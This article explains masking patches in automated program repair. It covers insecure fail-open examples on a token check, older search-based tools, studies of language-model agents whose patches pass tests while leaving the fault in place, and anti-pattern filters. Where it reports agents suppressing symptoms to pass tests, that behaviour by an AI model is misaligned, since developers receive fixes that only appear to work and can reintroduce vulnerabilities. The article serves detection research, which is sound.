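# Detecting patches that hide bugs: anti-pattern rules, patch-correctness classifiers and generated tests

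## What is a masking patch, and why do tests accept it?

Automated program repair uses software to fix bugs in other software. A repair tool tries out edits to a faulty program's source code and returns a set of edits called a patch. The research tools of the 2010s searched through small mechanical edits, such as deleting a line or copying one from elsewhere in the program. Coding agents, which are language models that read a repository, edit it and run tests in a loop, now do similar work. In either case, the usual check for accepting a patch is whether it passes the program's test suite.

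A masking patch removes a bug's only symptom but leaves the bug in place. When a test fails because the program crashes, any edit that stops the crash may make the test pass. A repair tool can stop the crash by fixing its cause, but also by deleting the line that crashes, making the program return before reaching it, or catching the error and continuing. A masking patch can leave the program worse than before, because people are more likely to notice a crash than a wrong answer.

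### Repair by passing tests

Gao, Noller and Roychoudhury (2022) describe the standard procedure in their survey of program repair. A repair tool starts from a buggy program and a test suite with at least one failing test. The failing tests expose the bug, and the passing tests represent behaviour that the patch must preserve. The tool ranks the places in the code likely to contain the fault, for instance by looking for statements that appear much more often in failing runs than in passing ones. It then edits one of those places, runs the tests, and stops if they all pass. Otherwise it tries the next candidate.

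Coding agents have more freedom, but they often accept patches on similar grounds. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes two well-known systems. SWE-agent can write and run its own code to reproduce a bug, while Agentless generates tests from the bug report and uses them to choose among candidate fixes. If a model misinterprets the report, its patch and its test can contain the same mistake.

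A patch is *plausible* if it passes every test available when it is accepted. A *correct* patch makes the program do what its developers intended, including on inputs that no test covers. It can be written differently from the developers' own fix, as were 45 of the 177 patches judged correct in a study cited by Wu and colleagues. A patch that is plausible but not correct is an *overfitting* patch.

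The term "overfitting" comes from machine learning. In 2015, Smith, Barr and colleagues, in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, treated the tests that guide a repair as training data and checked the result on a second, held-out suite. They ran the repair tool GenProg on hundreds of buggy homework programs. The median GenProg patch passed all of the tests that had guided it but only 75% of the held-out ones. The programs were only a couple of dozen lines long, so the 75% is weak evidence about large systems, but it shows that a patch can pass all the tests that guided it and still be wrong, even in a tiny program. The students also overfitted when they fixed their own code. Language models overfit too, and *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) studies this in their fixes for real repository issues.

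A *masking patch* is an overfitting patch that removes the sign of a fault (a crash, an error or a failed check) but leaves the fault in place. Whether anyone catches it depends on the *oracle*, which is whatever decides if the program's behaviour is right. An oracle can be a test assertion, a crash detector, a trusted fix or a person. *A Comprehensive Study of Code-removal Patches in Automated Program Repair* (Ginelli, Martinez and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes failing tests, in which the program violates an assertion, from crashing tests, in which it throws an exception. In Bears, a collection of 251 reproducible bugs from 72 projects, about a third of the broken builds had a single crashing test and no other failure. For those bugs, a patch that suppresses one exception can remove the only evidence of the fault.

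### Five patches for one crash

The invented example below shows the differences. Its Python function decides whether to accept a login token. The token's "exp" field holds its expiry time in seconds, and `now` holds the current time in the same form.

```python
def is_valid(token, now):
    claims = decode(token)
    if claims["exp"] < now:
        return False
    return True
```

Another service starts issuing tokens whose "exp" is a string of digits. Python cannot order a string against an integer, so the comparison raises a `TypeError` and the function crashes. The five patches below each show the code that follows the `decode` line.

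```python
# D: delete the expiry check
return True

# R: return before the check
return True
if claims["exp"] < now:
    return False
return True

# E: swallow the exception
try:
    if claims["exp"] < now:
        return False
except TypeError:
    return True
return True

# G: guard against the awkward type
if not isinstance(claims["exp"], int):
    return True
if claims["exp"] < now:
    return False
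return True

# C: convert, then compare
if int(claims["exp"]) < now:
    return False
return True
```

Patch C is correct. The other four are masking patches. They stop the crash, but the function still cannot determine whether a string token has expired. Three tests differ in how well they distinguish these patches from C.

| Test | Right answer | Unpatched | D | R | E | G | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
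| Unexpired string token | True | crash | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Expired integer token | False | pass | fail | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| Expired string token | False | crash | fail | fail | fail | fail | pass |

A developer working from the bug report would most naturally test an unexpired string token, because the report describes a crash on a valid token. All five patches pass this test. If a repair tool has only this test, it will return whichever patch its search reaches first.

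Two measures describe how well a method filters such patches. The *detection rate* is the share of overfitting patches that the method rejects, and a *false rejection* is a correct patch that it rejects. The test with the expired integer token rejects D and R, two of the four overfitting patches, so its detection rate is 50%. The test with the expired string token rejects all four, and neither test rejects the correct patch, C. A ban on edits to `is_valid` would also reject all four, but it would reject C too. A detection rate therefore means little without the number of false rejections.

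It is tempting to conclude that the project merely needed a better test suite before the bug appeared. For D and R that is right, since any old test with an expired token would have caught them. For E and G it is wrong. Every old test that expected an answer from `is_valid` must have used an "exp" that Python could compare with `now`, which in practice means an integer. Given an integer, E runs the original comparison and catches nothing. G's guard does not apply, and the original comparison runs there too. Both patches return exactly what the unpatched function returned, so a developer could have written a thousand integer tests without separating either of them from C. (An expired token with a fractional "exp" would expose G, though not E.)

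Coverage figures don't reveal the problem either. The unexpired string token reaches the new `return True` in E and G, the expired integer token reaches `return False`, and any ordinary valid token reaches the last line, so every line runs and every test passes. Wu and colleagues point out that a test can execute a changed statement without checking the behaviour that the change affects.

The useful test combines a string with a date in the past, and somebody has to specify that the correct output is `False`. Tools can generate inputs automatically but in general cannot generate the right outputs, which *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2018) calls the oracle problem. A crash detector doesn't help with E, because E no longer crashes, and it can even mislead. Given the string "soon" as an expiry time, C raises a `ValueError` and E returns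 `True`, so a tool that checked only for crashes would rate E above C.

### Failing open

Given "soon", C crashes, which at least rejects the token, while E and G accept it. Security engineers call this behaviour *failing open*. MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, defines it as a design in which a program that meets an error falls back to a less secure state than it needs to. According to the entry, developers usually choose such a design because they want the program to "fail functional" and to save on administration and support. Automated repair favours failing open for much the same reason, since the program has to keep working to pass the failing test, and the most permissive answer is often the easiest way to achieve that.

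NIST's *CVE-2026-25537 Detail* describes a vulnerability much like Patch G in jsonwebtoken, a Rust library that validates tokens of this kind. When "exp" or "nbf" (the time before which a token is not yet valid) arrived as a string instead of a number, the library marked the field as unparseable and then treated it as absent. It then skipped the time check, even if the application had enabled it, unless the application had also listed the field as required. Tests that used only well-formed tokens would not have found the problem, which was fixed in version 10.3.0.

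### Where the concern came from

The worry about patches that delete functionality dates largely from Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. They re-examined the published patches of three repair tools for C programs. GenProg combines and mutates edits with a genetic algorithm, RSRepair tries edits at random, and AE searches deterministically. The published results were impressive. On a shared set of 105 defects, GenProg's developers had reported fixes for 55 and AE's for 54, while RSRepair's had reported fixing all 24 of the defects they tried. (Qi and colleagues note that 36 of the 105 were deliberate changes in functionality and not bugs at all.)

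Qi and colleagues applied the patches, recompiled the programs and compared the outputs with the correct ones.

| Tool | Patches examined | Plausible | Correct | Plausible and equivalent to one deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 5 | 104 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 4 | 37 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 | 22 |

The last column counts patches that amount to removing a single statement or block, or to inserting a single return or exit. In the running example, these are D and R. Such patches make up 163 of the 181 plausible patches across the three tools, or 90%. Many did not look like deletions, so Qi and colleagues had to work out what the edited code did. For RSRepair, they examined only the first five patches per defect, so its row is a sample. The verdicts are unusually solid because, for every incorrect patch, they had a test case that exposed it.

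Most of the patches were not even plausible. They were accepted because the scripts that ran the tests had weak oracles. For the image library libtiff, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program exited with code 0, not that it produced the right image. For the language PHP, the test harness used the patched PHP interpreter to run the script that judged the patch. The harness read only part of the exit status, so it could record a success when the patch made the interpreter crash with a memory error. Only 29 of GenProg's 196 PHP patches were plausible.

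The plausible patches that did damage followed the same pattern as patch D. A program has a faulty check, one test makes it fire when it shouldn't, and no test checks that it fires when it should, so the tool removes it. In libtiff the check guarded against integer overflow, and deleting it brought back a vulnerability from an earlier version that let remote attackers run arbitrary code. Other patches broke ordinary functions, such as decompressing non-empty files. Deletion wasn't always harmful. The web server lighttpd refused to start when it met an unknown configuration setting, and the patches at least let it start.

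Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a repair tool that can only remove functionality. Kali forces an if condition to be always true or always false, inserts a return, or deletes a statement. It tries these edits on the 500 most suspicious statements and accepts an edit if all tests pass. On the 105 defects, it found plausible patches for 27 and correct ones for 3. GenProg found plausible patches for 18 and correct ones for 2, compared with 27 and 3 for AE, and 10 and 2 for RSRepair on its smaller set. Kali did as well as tools that can write new logic, which is hard to explain unless removing functionality was often enough to pass the tests. Qi and colleagues did not recommend Kali for finding correct fixes, but they thought its patches could help locate the faulty code, since many changed the same line or function that the developers later changed.

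A Java version of Kali produced a clear example of a masking patch. In a charting library, a method called `draw` threw an exception when a chart had no data. The tool inserted `if (true) return;` at the top of the method, so it never drew anything. Xiong and colleagues explain that the patch passed because the tests checked only that `draw` threw no exception, not that a chart appeared. In a second case from their paper, the weakness was in the test inputs rather than the oracle. Nopol, a tool that repairs conditions, prevented an exception by making a whole loop depend on a parameter that happened to be true in every passing test and false in every failing one. The tests did check the output, but it happened to be correct for the inputs they used.

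Stronger tests exposed the bad patches but did not lead GenProg to correct ones. Qi and colleagues corrected the scripts, added tests to rule out each incorrect GenProg patch, and ran GenProg again. It returned 13 new patches for two defects, all incorrect. After they added two more tests, it returned none. GenProg failed partly because its possible edits seldom included a correct fix. A later tool, SPR, could express correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, and GenProg could express only 3 of those. Rejecting a masking patch protects the developer from a false repair, but the bug still has to be fixed.

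A filter also can't reject every deletion, because some are correct. One of Kali's correct patches disabled an if statement in PHP's `substr_compare` function by making its condition always false. Ginelli and colleagues show that the developers' own fix removed that if statement entirely. Any rule that rejects patches for the kind of edit they make, including the seven anti-pattern rules that researchers later wrote for this purpose, must reject deletions like D but accept deletions like this one.

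## Which masking edits do language models make?

The search-based tools of the 2010s mostly passed tests by removing code. Language models more often keep the old code and add code around it, so a detector that looks for deletions will find nothing in many of their patches. The fullest evidence comes from *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), which compares models' patches with the developers' own on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. The benchmark counts an issue as resolved if the model's patch passes a set of tests.

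### Code that models leave in place

Ebrahimi and colleagues compared five submissions from July to November 2025, by GLM-4.6, GPT-5, Kimi K2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Salesforce's SAGE. All five ran in the same agent framework, OpenHands, so differences in their editing habits are less likely to come from different tools. In 377 of the 500 tasks, the reference fix removes at least one line of non-test code outright. The comparison used the 254 of these tasks that all five models solved (197) or all five failed (57).

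The main measure is *deletion recall*, the share of the lines deleted by the developers that the model also deleted. A model that deletes three of the developers' four lines has a recall of 75%, even if it also deletes two other lines. Ebrahimi and colleagues averaged recall over tasks, so a task with one deleted line counts as much as a task with twenty.

On the solved tasks, mean recall ranged from 65.2% for Kimi K2 to 71.7% for Opus 4.5. On the failed tasks, it ranged from 19.8% to 30.4%. Median recall on the solved tasks, however, was 100% for every model, so in at least half of those tasks each model deleted everything the developers had deleted.

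The models edited the right file for more than 92% of the lines that developers deleted, and the right function, class or module for 68% to 74%. They removed the exact line in only 45% to 52% of cases.

One possible explanation is that the issue never told the model to delete anything. To test this, Ebrahimi and colleagues built CanItDelete, a set of 200 tasks from real commits in which the model is told to remove something and the correct edit only deletes code. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 79% of the tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol on 74%, and the weakest of the twelve models on 18%. Explicitly telling models not to work around the code raised or lowered success rates by at most 2.5 percentage points. Listing the exact lines to delete helped more, but GPT-5.6 Sol still reached only 80.5%, and its failures were now mostly from deleting too much or adding code.

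Training can shift a model from deleting too little code toward deleting too much. When Ebrahimi and colleagues added 12,821 deletion examples to a small model's training data, its rate of incomplete deletions on CanItDelete fell from 80.4% to 66.5%, but its rate of excessive deletions rose from 10.6% to 16.8%. If larger models respond in the same way, detectors may again have to handle more deletions.

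### Guard-and-Go

Ebrahimi and colleagues also examined what models write instead of deleting. They had another language model, MiniMax-M2.7, sort 2,358 patches from the five submissions into three groups and quote lines from the patches to support each label.

| Label | What the patch does | Patches | Passed the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete-and-Replace | Removes or replaces most of the code that the developers removed | 1,197 | 85.2% |
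| Guard-and-Go | Keeps that code and adds a condition or bypass around it | 684 | 72.2% |
| Non-reference alternative | Addresses the issue somewhere else | 477 | 39.6% |

Guard-and-Go accounts for 29.0% of both the passing patches (494 of 1,703) and the failing ones (190 of 655), so knowing whether a patch passes the tests doesn't help predict whether it belongs to this group. The sorting covered the whole benchmark, including tasks in which the developers removed no line outright. For those tasks, it is hard to say what keeping the removed code means.

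MiniMax-M2.7 then assigned 550 of the 684 Guard-and-Go patches to one of ten structural forms and declined to classify the other 134.

| Form | What the patch does | Cases | Passed the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retained path as live fallback | Guards the reported case and runs the old logic on every other input | 221 | 68.3% |
| Special-case carve-out | Adds a branch or loosens a precondition for one kind of input | 95 | 52.6% |
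| Missing-element bypass | Returns a default when something the code needs is absent | 60 | 81.7% |
| Failure-site symptom patch | Suppresses or offsets the symptom where it appears and leaves the code that produces it | 51 | 66.7% |
| Exception capture | Catches an exception from the old logic and returns a default | 43 | 53.5% |
| Missing-functionality injection | Adds logic or parameters where the developers restructured the code | 35 | 74.3% |
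| Post-hoc output correction | Lets the faulty calculation finish, then corrects its result | 20 | 80.0% |
| Upstream reroute | Diverts inputs so that the old branch can no longer run | 10 | 90.0% |
| Parallel duplicate path | Keeps logic that the developers merged and adds a second route | 8 | 87.5% |
| Value-compatibility shim | Restores an old constant or decoding rule for one input | 7 | 71.4% |

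One of the researchers checked 50 of these labels, five per form, and the quoted code fit its form's definition each time. That check did not cover whether the patches were correct. The failure-site symptom patch comes close to the definition of a masking patch, but several of the other forms can be good repairs.

The login-token example shows how Guard-and-Go differs from masking. The correct patch, C, replaces the original comparison with one that converts the expiry time first. Patches E and G keep the original comparison and route around it, so they are Guard-and-Go as well as masking. But the following patch, K, also keeps the comparison behind a new condition, and it is correct:

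```python
# K: convert strings, keep the comparison
if isinstance(claims["exp"], str):
    claims["exp"] = int(claims["exp"])
if claims["exp"] < now:
    return False
return True
```

Patch D is a masking patch that deletes the expiry check. Because it removes the code that the developers removed, it would fall under Delete-and-Replace, the group with the highest pass rate, and not under Guard-and-Go.

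### Checks that fail if the old code remains

Ebrahimi and colleagues wrote *deletion-sensitive checks* to measure how much the original tests overlook. Each check reads the source file, without running the program, and fails if particular lines that the reference fix deletes are still there. They started from 69 tasks in which deletions make up at least a quarter of the reference fix, and chose the most important deletion in each, such as a removed condition. They then excluded tasks where a listed test already covered that deletion, which left 39. For 34 of these, they produced a check that failed on the original code and passed after the reference fix.

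Four newer models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro) attempted the 34 tasks. Of their 136 attempts, 86 passed the original tests, and 57 of those also passed the new check. The other 29, about a third, kept the targeted code. Each model produced between six and eight of these patches, so the problem is not limited to the 2025 submissions.

That third overstates the rate on ordinary tasks, because the 34 tasks involve unusually large deletions that no listed test covered. It also doesn't measure how many patches are wrong. Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that a repair may keep the targeted code and still satisfy the specification, and they did not establish how many of the 29 patches misbehave.

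A similar check that fails if the token function still contains the original comparison would correctly reject R, E and G, but wrongly accept D, because D deletes the comparison. Its detection rate would be 75%. It would also wrongly reject K, one of the two correct patches.

### Old deletions and new ones

Qi and colleagues' 90% for deletion-like patches and the 29.0% for Guard-and-Go measure different things on different programs, so they show a change of style but not its size. A fairer comparison would run old and new tools on the same bugs. *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (Ho, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) did so with 150 Java regression bugs, which appear when a change breaks something that used to work. Six older tools, including the Java versions of GenProg and Kali, produced no plausible patches, so there were no old deletions to compare.

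Some of the plausible but incorrect patches that language models produced were deletions. The best setup used GPT-4o, with feedback from the tests and details of the change that had caused the bug. On the full set of 200 Java and Python bugs, it produced 107 plausible patches, of which only 39 were correct. In a library for reading ZIP archives, a new check returned early if an entry's compressed size was zero, which caused valid entries to be skipped. GPT-4o deleted the check, while the developers, who had added it to prevent read errors, narrowed it. In another case, GPT-4o removed a block that ran only if a certain file existed, and the tests never ran that block because none of them created the file.

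GPT-4o could also add too many guards. A decoder for position messages needed one check that enough bytes remained before it read a status field, but GPT-4o added six. When two or three bytes were left, one of these checks skipped the device time without consuming those bytes, so the decoder read them as the status and produced a wrong position record. The patch passed the tests because none of them sent a message cut off at that point.

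### Why failure taxonomies give no masking rate

Ho and colleagues sorted 59 failed repairs by cause. They attributed 26 to a wrong diagnosis, 14 to weak tests, 12 to information the model could not see and 7 to excessive changes. These shares don't estimate how common each cause is, because they sampled set groups of plausible and implausible patches. The categories also describe why a repair failed, not which edit the model made. The deleted file block and the six guards both passed their tests, but they classed the first as "weak test suite" and the second as "over-repair".

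Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?*, inspected more patches and came closer to identifying the edits. They read 812 repairs of Java bugs by Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 and found what they call repair hallucinations in 72.7%, or about 590. The term covers any patch that departs from the intended repair, even one that doesn't compile. About 16% of the 590 passed all the developers' tests. One of these patches addressed a crash that occurred when copying an empty time series. Claude added a special case for empty series and kept the old copying routine, whereas the developers rewrote that routine.

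Two of their categories concern conditions, with 14 patches that added unnecessary conditional logic and 20 that contained an incorrect boundary check. Neither number is a count of permissive guards, because both categories include patches that passed and patches that failed. The boundary-check category also includes a patch in which Claude removed a guard that the developers had only widened.

*Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) classifies the 243 failures among 900 attempts by agents using Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The largest group, with 90 cases, consisted of errors in strategy and logic, such as partial fixes. Masking patches pass their tests, so a study of failed attempts can't count them. However, one Django task shows that a ban on exception handlers could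 exclude correct fixes. The developers' own fix catches three types of exception, and the model's patch failed the tests because it caught only two of them.

The same is true of guards and early returns. *LLM-Based Repair of Static Nullability Errors* (Karimipour, Joos and colleagues, 2025) examines the repair of warnings from a static checker that flags uses of possibly null Java values. The checker takes the place of the failing test, and a model can silence it without handling the null value properly. Two baselines, a single prompt and the coding agent mini-SWE-agent, removed 72% and 78% of 1,119 warnings across 12 projects, but they caused test failures in 8 of them.

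In one example, a program moves a marker to the centre of a map that may not exist. A plain prompt yields a patch that does nothing when the map is null, but elsewhere the project uses the default point (-1, -1) in the same situation. A patch that used this default would also be a null check, and would differ only in what happens when the map is null. Karimipour and colleagues built NullRepair, which shows the model how the rest of the project treats the value. It removed fewer warnings (63%), but all tests still passed in 10 of the 12 projects. NullRepair sometimes inserts an early `return null`, but only where the method may return null and the checker finds no problem in the code that calls it.

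### A vendor's figure for everyday code

Benchmarks give little evidence of how often such code reaches real projects. The most prominent figure comes from GitClear's 2026 report, *The Maintainability Gap*, which claims that error-masking constructs rose 47%. Ebrahimi and colleagues repeat this claim. GitClear sells a code review tool, as Stack Overflow's *Is AI making your code worse* (2024) notes. According to LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026), GitClear examined 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026 and counted blocks that catch exceptions, operators that silently skip a missing object, and stubbed methods that hide unexpected input.

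The 47% figure comes from a report by the vendor's chief executive, Bill Harding. It measures growth in certain constructs, not in masking. Many exception handlers are correct, and we can't tell from the figure how many were wrong before or after the rise. It also doesn't isolate the effect of AI, since AI-assisted commits made up only a quarter of the total. The rise fits the pattern in the benchmark studies, but it can't be used to estimate how often any masking edit occurs.

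### Counts for each masking edit

Measuring how often models make each masking edit requires knowing which edit each patch makes, whether it passes the tests and whether it is correct. None of these studies reports all three together. The closest figures come from multiplying the number of cases in each of Ebrahimi and colleagues' forms by that form's pass rate.

| Masking edit | Nearest count among 1,703 passing patches |
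|---|---|
| Deleted check | No count |
| Early return | No count |
| Swallowed exception | 23 exception captures (1.4%) |
| Permissive guard | 49 missing-element bypasses (2.9%) |

The two numbers are counts of candidates, some of which may be correct repairs. They also leave out some cases, because the ten forms cover only Guard-and-Go patches and 134 of those patches have none of the ten forms. The figure for guards is especially uncertain because another 151 passing patches are live fallbacks and 50 are special-case carve-outs, any of which might be too permissive. If all of them were, the share would be about 15% instead of 3%.

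There is only indirect evidence on deleted checks. On the tasks that all five models solved, between 26% and 34% of the lines a model deleted in an average task were lines that the developers had kept. Ebrahimi and colleagues did not report how many of those were checks. None of these studies has a separate category for early returns, and a guard that returns early could belong to several of the ten forms.

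Another 34 passing patches are failure-site symptom patches, which may use any of the four edits. With the exception captures and missing-element bypasses, they total 106 patches, about 6% of those that passed. These would be good candidates to run on new inputs to see how many leave the fault in place.

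## How do anti-pattern rules reject a patch?

An anti-pattern rule rejects a patch for the kind of edit it makes, regardless of the test results. It never runs the program, so it needs no new inputs or oracle. The best-known set of rules is in *Anti-patterns in Search-Based Program Repair*. Tan, Yoshida and colleagues (2016) wrote its seven rules after studying bad patches from GenProg and SPR, two repair tools for C. SPR fills in repair templates, many of them for if conditions.

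### From bad patches to seven rules

Tan and colleagues read the patches that GenProg and SPR had produced for the GenProg benchmark, the same 105 defects that Qi and colleagues had re-examined. They judged 50 of GenProg's 53 patches and 28 of SPR's 40 to be overfitting. For each of these, they asked why it passed the tests and how it differed from the developers' fix. They found 14 features of the edits themselves that bad patches shared but correct patches lacked, such as deleting a return statement or inserting a condition that is always true.

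GenProg deleted an if-statement in 28% of its overfitting patches. SPR inserted a contradiction, meaning a condition that can never hold, in 39% of its overfitting patches, while GenProg did so in none. A contradiction disables code without deleting it, so a rule that only bans deletions would not catch it.

Tan and colleagues report that every overfitting patch had at least one of the 14 features, and that no correct patches did except those for one PHP defect and one Python defect. But their percentages for GenProg's overfitting patches add up to only 76% across the 14 features, so at least 12 of those 50 patches must have had none.

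They then merged the features into seven rules, several of which refer to the program's *control-flow graph* (CFG), which shows the orders in which its statements can run. Each node is a group of statements that always run together, in order, and arrows lead to the nodes that can come next. The test in an if-statement ends a node because execution can go two ways from there. An *exit node* is one where execution leaves the function or the program, for example at a return statement.

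| Rule | Forbidden edit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Anti-delete CFG exit node | Deleting a return, an exit call, an assertion or a call to a function with "error" in its name | Removes the `exit(-2)` that follows a message about a malformed image file |
| 2. Anti-delete control statement | Deleting an if, a switch or a loop | Removes the if-else that checks whether a call inside PHP succeeded |
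| 3. Anti-delete single-statement CFG | Deleting the only statement in a node | Removes `ret = 1`, which reports a failure |
| 4. Anti-delete set-before-if | Deleting an assignment to a variable that a later if tests | Removes the line that sets `tmp` before `if (tmp != 0) goto bad` |
| 5. Anti-delete loop-counter update | Deleting an assignment, inside a loop, to a variable in the loop's stopping condition | Removes `x++` from a loop that runs while `x > 5` |
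| 6. Anti-append early exit | Inserting a return or goto anywhere but at the end of a node | Inserts `if (type != 0) return;` before PHP reports an error |
| 7. Anti-append trivial condition | Adding a condition that is always true or always false | Adds `&& !(1)` to an if condition, so the code under it never runs |

Most of the rules address a specific weakness in test suites. Rule 1 is for tests that check only an exit status or an assertion, because a patch that deletes the exit call or the assertion changes the only thing being checked. Rule 5 is for tests that check only whether an error appears within a time limit, since a program stuck in an endless loop would pass. Tan and colleagues aim rule 4 directly at masking. If a patch deletes the line that records an error, a later `if` statement can't detect the error, and the vulnerability is hidden.

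Rules 5 and 7 are hard to automate. A program can easily recognise `!(1)` as always false, but Ghanbari (2019) points out in *Validation of Automatically Generated Patches* that no program can decide in general whether a condition always holds, or whether a statement is what makes a loop end. Tan and colleagues use approximations instead. For rule 5 they only compare variable names, and for rule 7 they combine simple logic with whatever a static analysis can establish about the variables' values.

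### The filtering procedure

A search-based tool builds each candidate patch from operations such as "delete this statement" or "insert that one here". A filter can therefore look at the operation directly and doesn't have to work out what the patch did. Tan and colleagues' procedure for the first six rules amounts to this:

```python
def is_antipattern(edit):
    s = edit.statement
    if edit.kind == "delete":
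        if only_statement_in_node(s):         # rule 3
            return True
        if is_exit(s) or is_control(s):       # rules 1 and 2
            return True
        if is_assignment(s):                  # rules 4 and 5
            return set_before_if(s) or updates_loop_counter(s)
    if edit.kind == "insert":                 # rule 6
        return is_exit(s) and not at_end_of_node(edit)
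    return False
```

Rule 7 needs a separate step because SPR first picks a template with a blank for the condition, and only later searches for conditions to fill it. The modified SPR runs the procedure above on the templates, then rejects each trivial condition as the search finds it.

Both steps happen before the tool runs the full test suite on a finished patch. *Anti-Patterns for Automatic Program Repairs* (Liu, 2016), a master's thesis that proposes its own rules for SPR, explains why this order is better. A check after the tests could reject the same patches, but only after the tool had needlessly compiled the program and run its tests, and the suite for a PHP bug has about 7,000 tests.

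### The rules and the login-token patches

The patches to `is_valid` show what the rules can and can't see.

| Patch | Kind of edit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| D (masking) | Deletes an if-statement | Rule 2 rejects it |
| R (masking) | Inserts a return before the comparison | Rule 6 rejects it |
| G (masking) | Inserts an if that contains a return | Rule 6 rejects it, if conditional returns count |
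| C (correct) | Changes a condition | No rule applies |
| K (correct) | Inserts an if that contains an assignment | No rule applies |

Patch E, which swallows the exception, is out of reach. Tan and colleagues wrote their rules for C, which has no exception handlers.

It is unclear whether rule 6 rejects patch G. The example that Tan and colleagues give for the rule, `if (type != 0) return;`, has the same shape as G, which suggests that it does. But their procedure checks only the statement that the patch inserts, and G inserts an if, which suggests that it doesn't. Another of their examples also suggests that the rule allows G. With the rules switched on, GenProg produced a correct patch for a PHP bug by inserting an if-block that ends in a `goto`, so the rules must have allowed it. The difference probably comes from the tools. SPR inserts a guarded return as a distinct kind of edit, which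 a filter can detect, whereas GenProg copied the whole if-block from elsewhere in the file.

Suppose that rule 6 does cover guarded returns. It then has a bigger problem than ambiguity, because ordinary input checks look just like G. Imagine a different bug in `is_valid`, in which a token with no "exp" field at all crashes the function, and the developers want the function to refuse such tokens. The correct fix goes in exactly the same place:

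```python
if "exp" not in claims:
    return False
```

G makes the program accept a doubtful token and this patch makes it reject one, but the rule checks only for the guarded return that both patches insert. It would have to reject both or accept both.

Liu raises a similar objection based on a real PHP bug. The first patch that SPR finds for this bug is correct and inserts a `break` inside an `if` statement. Liu believes that the early-exit rule would reject this patch. The published rule lists returns and gotos but not breaks, so it may not reject this patch, but it would reject a correct fix that inserted a return inside an `if` statement.

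The deletion rules have the opposite fault of letting some obvious masking patches through. Tan and colleagues show the benefit of their rules using a crash in findutils, a set of Unix tools for searching directories. The program moved on to the next command-line argument too early and then read past the end of the list. The developers fixed this by moving the step to after the read. Without the rules, GenProg deleted the only return statement in an unrelated function, which rule 1 forbids. With the rules on, it deleted the line that crashed. Tan and colleagues prefer this second patch, and it does at least point to the right function. But it plainly masks the bug, because the program avoids the crash by never computing the value that the line was meant to compute. No rule forbids this deletion, since the line is an ordinary assignment with other statements around it.

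### Results on 86 bugs

Tan and colleagues ran SPR and GenProg with and without the rules on 86 bugs in 12 C programs. Forty-nine of the bugs came from CoREBench, which collects real errors from coreutils, findutils, grep and make. The rest came from the GenProg benchmark (37 bugs for SPR and 42 for GenProg). CoREBench is the fairer test because the rules came from reading patches for the GenProg benchmark.

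On CoREBench, the rules cut the number of plausible patches SPR returned from 87 to 54. Neither tool found a correct patch for any CoREBench bug, so the 33 removed patches and the 54 remaining ones were all wrong, and these results can't be used to measure how often the rules reject correct patches. Without the rules, SPR produced an overfitting patch for 34 of the bugs, and it still produced one for all 34 with the rules on.

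The same thing shows up across both benchmarks if we count only the best patch for each bug.

| Tool | Bugs with a correct patch | Bugs with only overfitting patches |
|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 3 | 73 |
| GenProg with rules | 2 | 70 |
| SPR | 12 | 59 |
| SPR with rules | 13 | 57 |

The rules removed more than a third of SPR's patches on CoREBench, but they hardly changed the number of bugs that ended up with a wrong patch. The rules fired often. Of the 76 bugs GenProg had patched without them, it returned the same patch for only 26 with the rules on, a different patch for 46, and no patch for 4. Most of the replacements were wrong in a different way. Tan and colleagues cite earlier work which found that the search space for one of these bugs can contain thousands of plausible patches, nearly all of them incorrect. If a rule forbids one, the search continues and finds another.

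Those 46 replacement patches were better in some respects. Fifteen changed the same line as the developers, compared with one of the patches they replaced. Another 12 changed the right function, and the other 19 removed or skipped less code than before. Tan and colleagues argue that a wrong patch in the right place is a useful hint, and they don't present the rules as a test of correctness. Their argument is fair if a developer will read the patch, but a hint doesn't help if a tool merges whatever passes.

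Two PHP bugs account for the changes in the number of correct patches. In the first, PHP reported an error in some cases where it should not have. SPR's original patch was the guarded return from the table of rules, which skipped both the error report and the lines after it that set the result. After rule 6 rejected this patch, SPR kept searching and found the correct one, which puts a condition on the error report alone. In the second bug (309892-309910 in the benchmark), the correct fix deletes an if-statement. GenProg had found this fix, but rule 2 forbids it, so GenProg returned a wrong patch instead.

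GenProg thus lost one of its three correct patches, too small a sample to estimate a rate. In other cases, returning no patch was the best available result. For one libtiff bug, SPR without the rules disabled a branch with a trivial condition. The correct repair needed changes to several statements, which SPR can't make. With the rules on, SPR returned no patch.

The rules cut the number of candidate patches by an average of 40% for GenProg and 28% for SPR. On bugs for which a tool found the same patch with and without the rules, the rules made GenProg 1.42 times as fast and SPR 1.69 times as fast.

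### Banning deletion alone

Five of the seven rules forbid deletions. To test whether a tool could simply avoid all deletions, Tan and colleagues ran a version of GenProg without a delete operation on CoREBench.

The version that couldn't delete anything removed code in other ways. Some of its patches inserted an early return that skipped many lines, as patch R does. The version with all seven rules removed less functionality on 5 bugs. It also changed the same line as the developers on 7 bugs where the no-deletion version didn't. When both versions found the same patch, the one with the rules was 1.2 times as fast.

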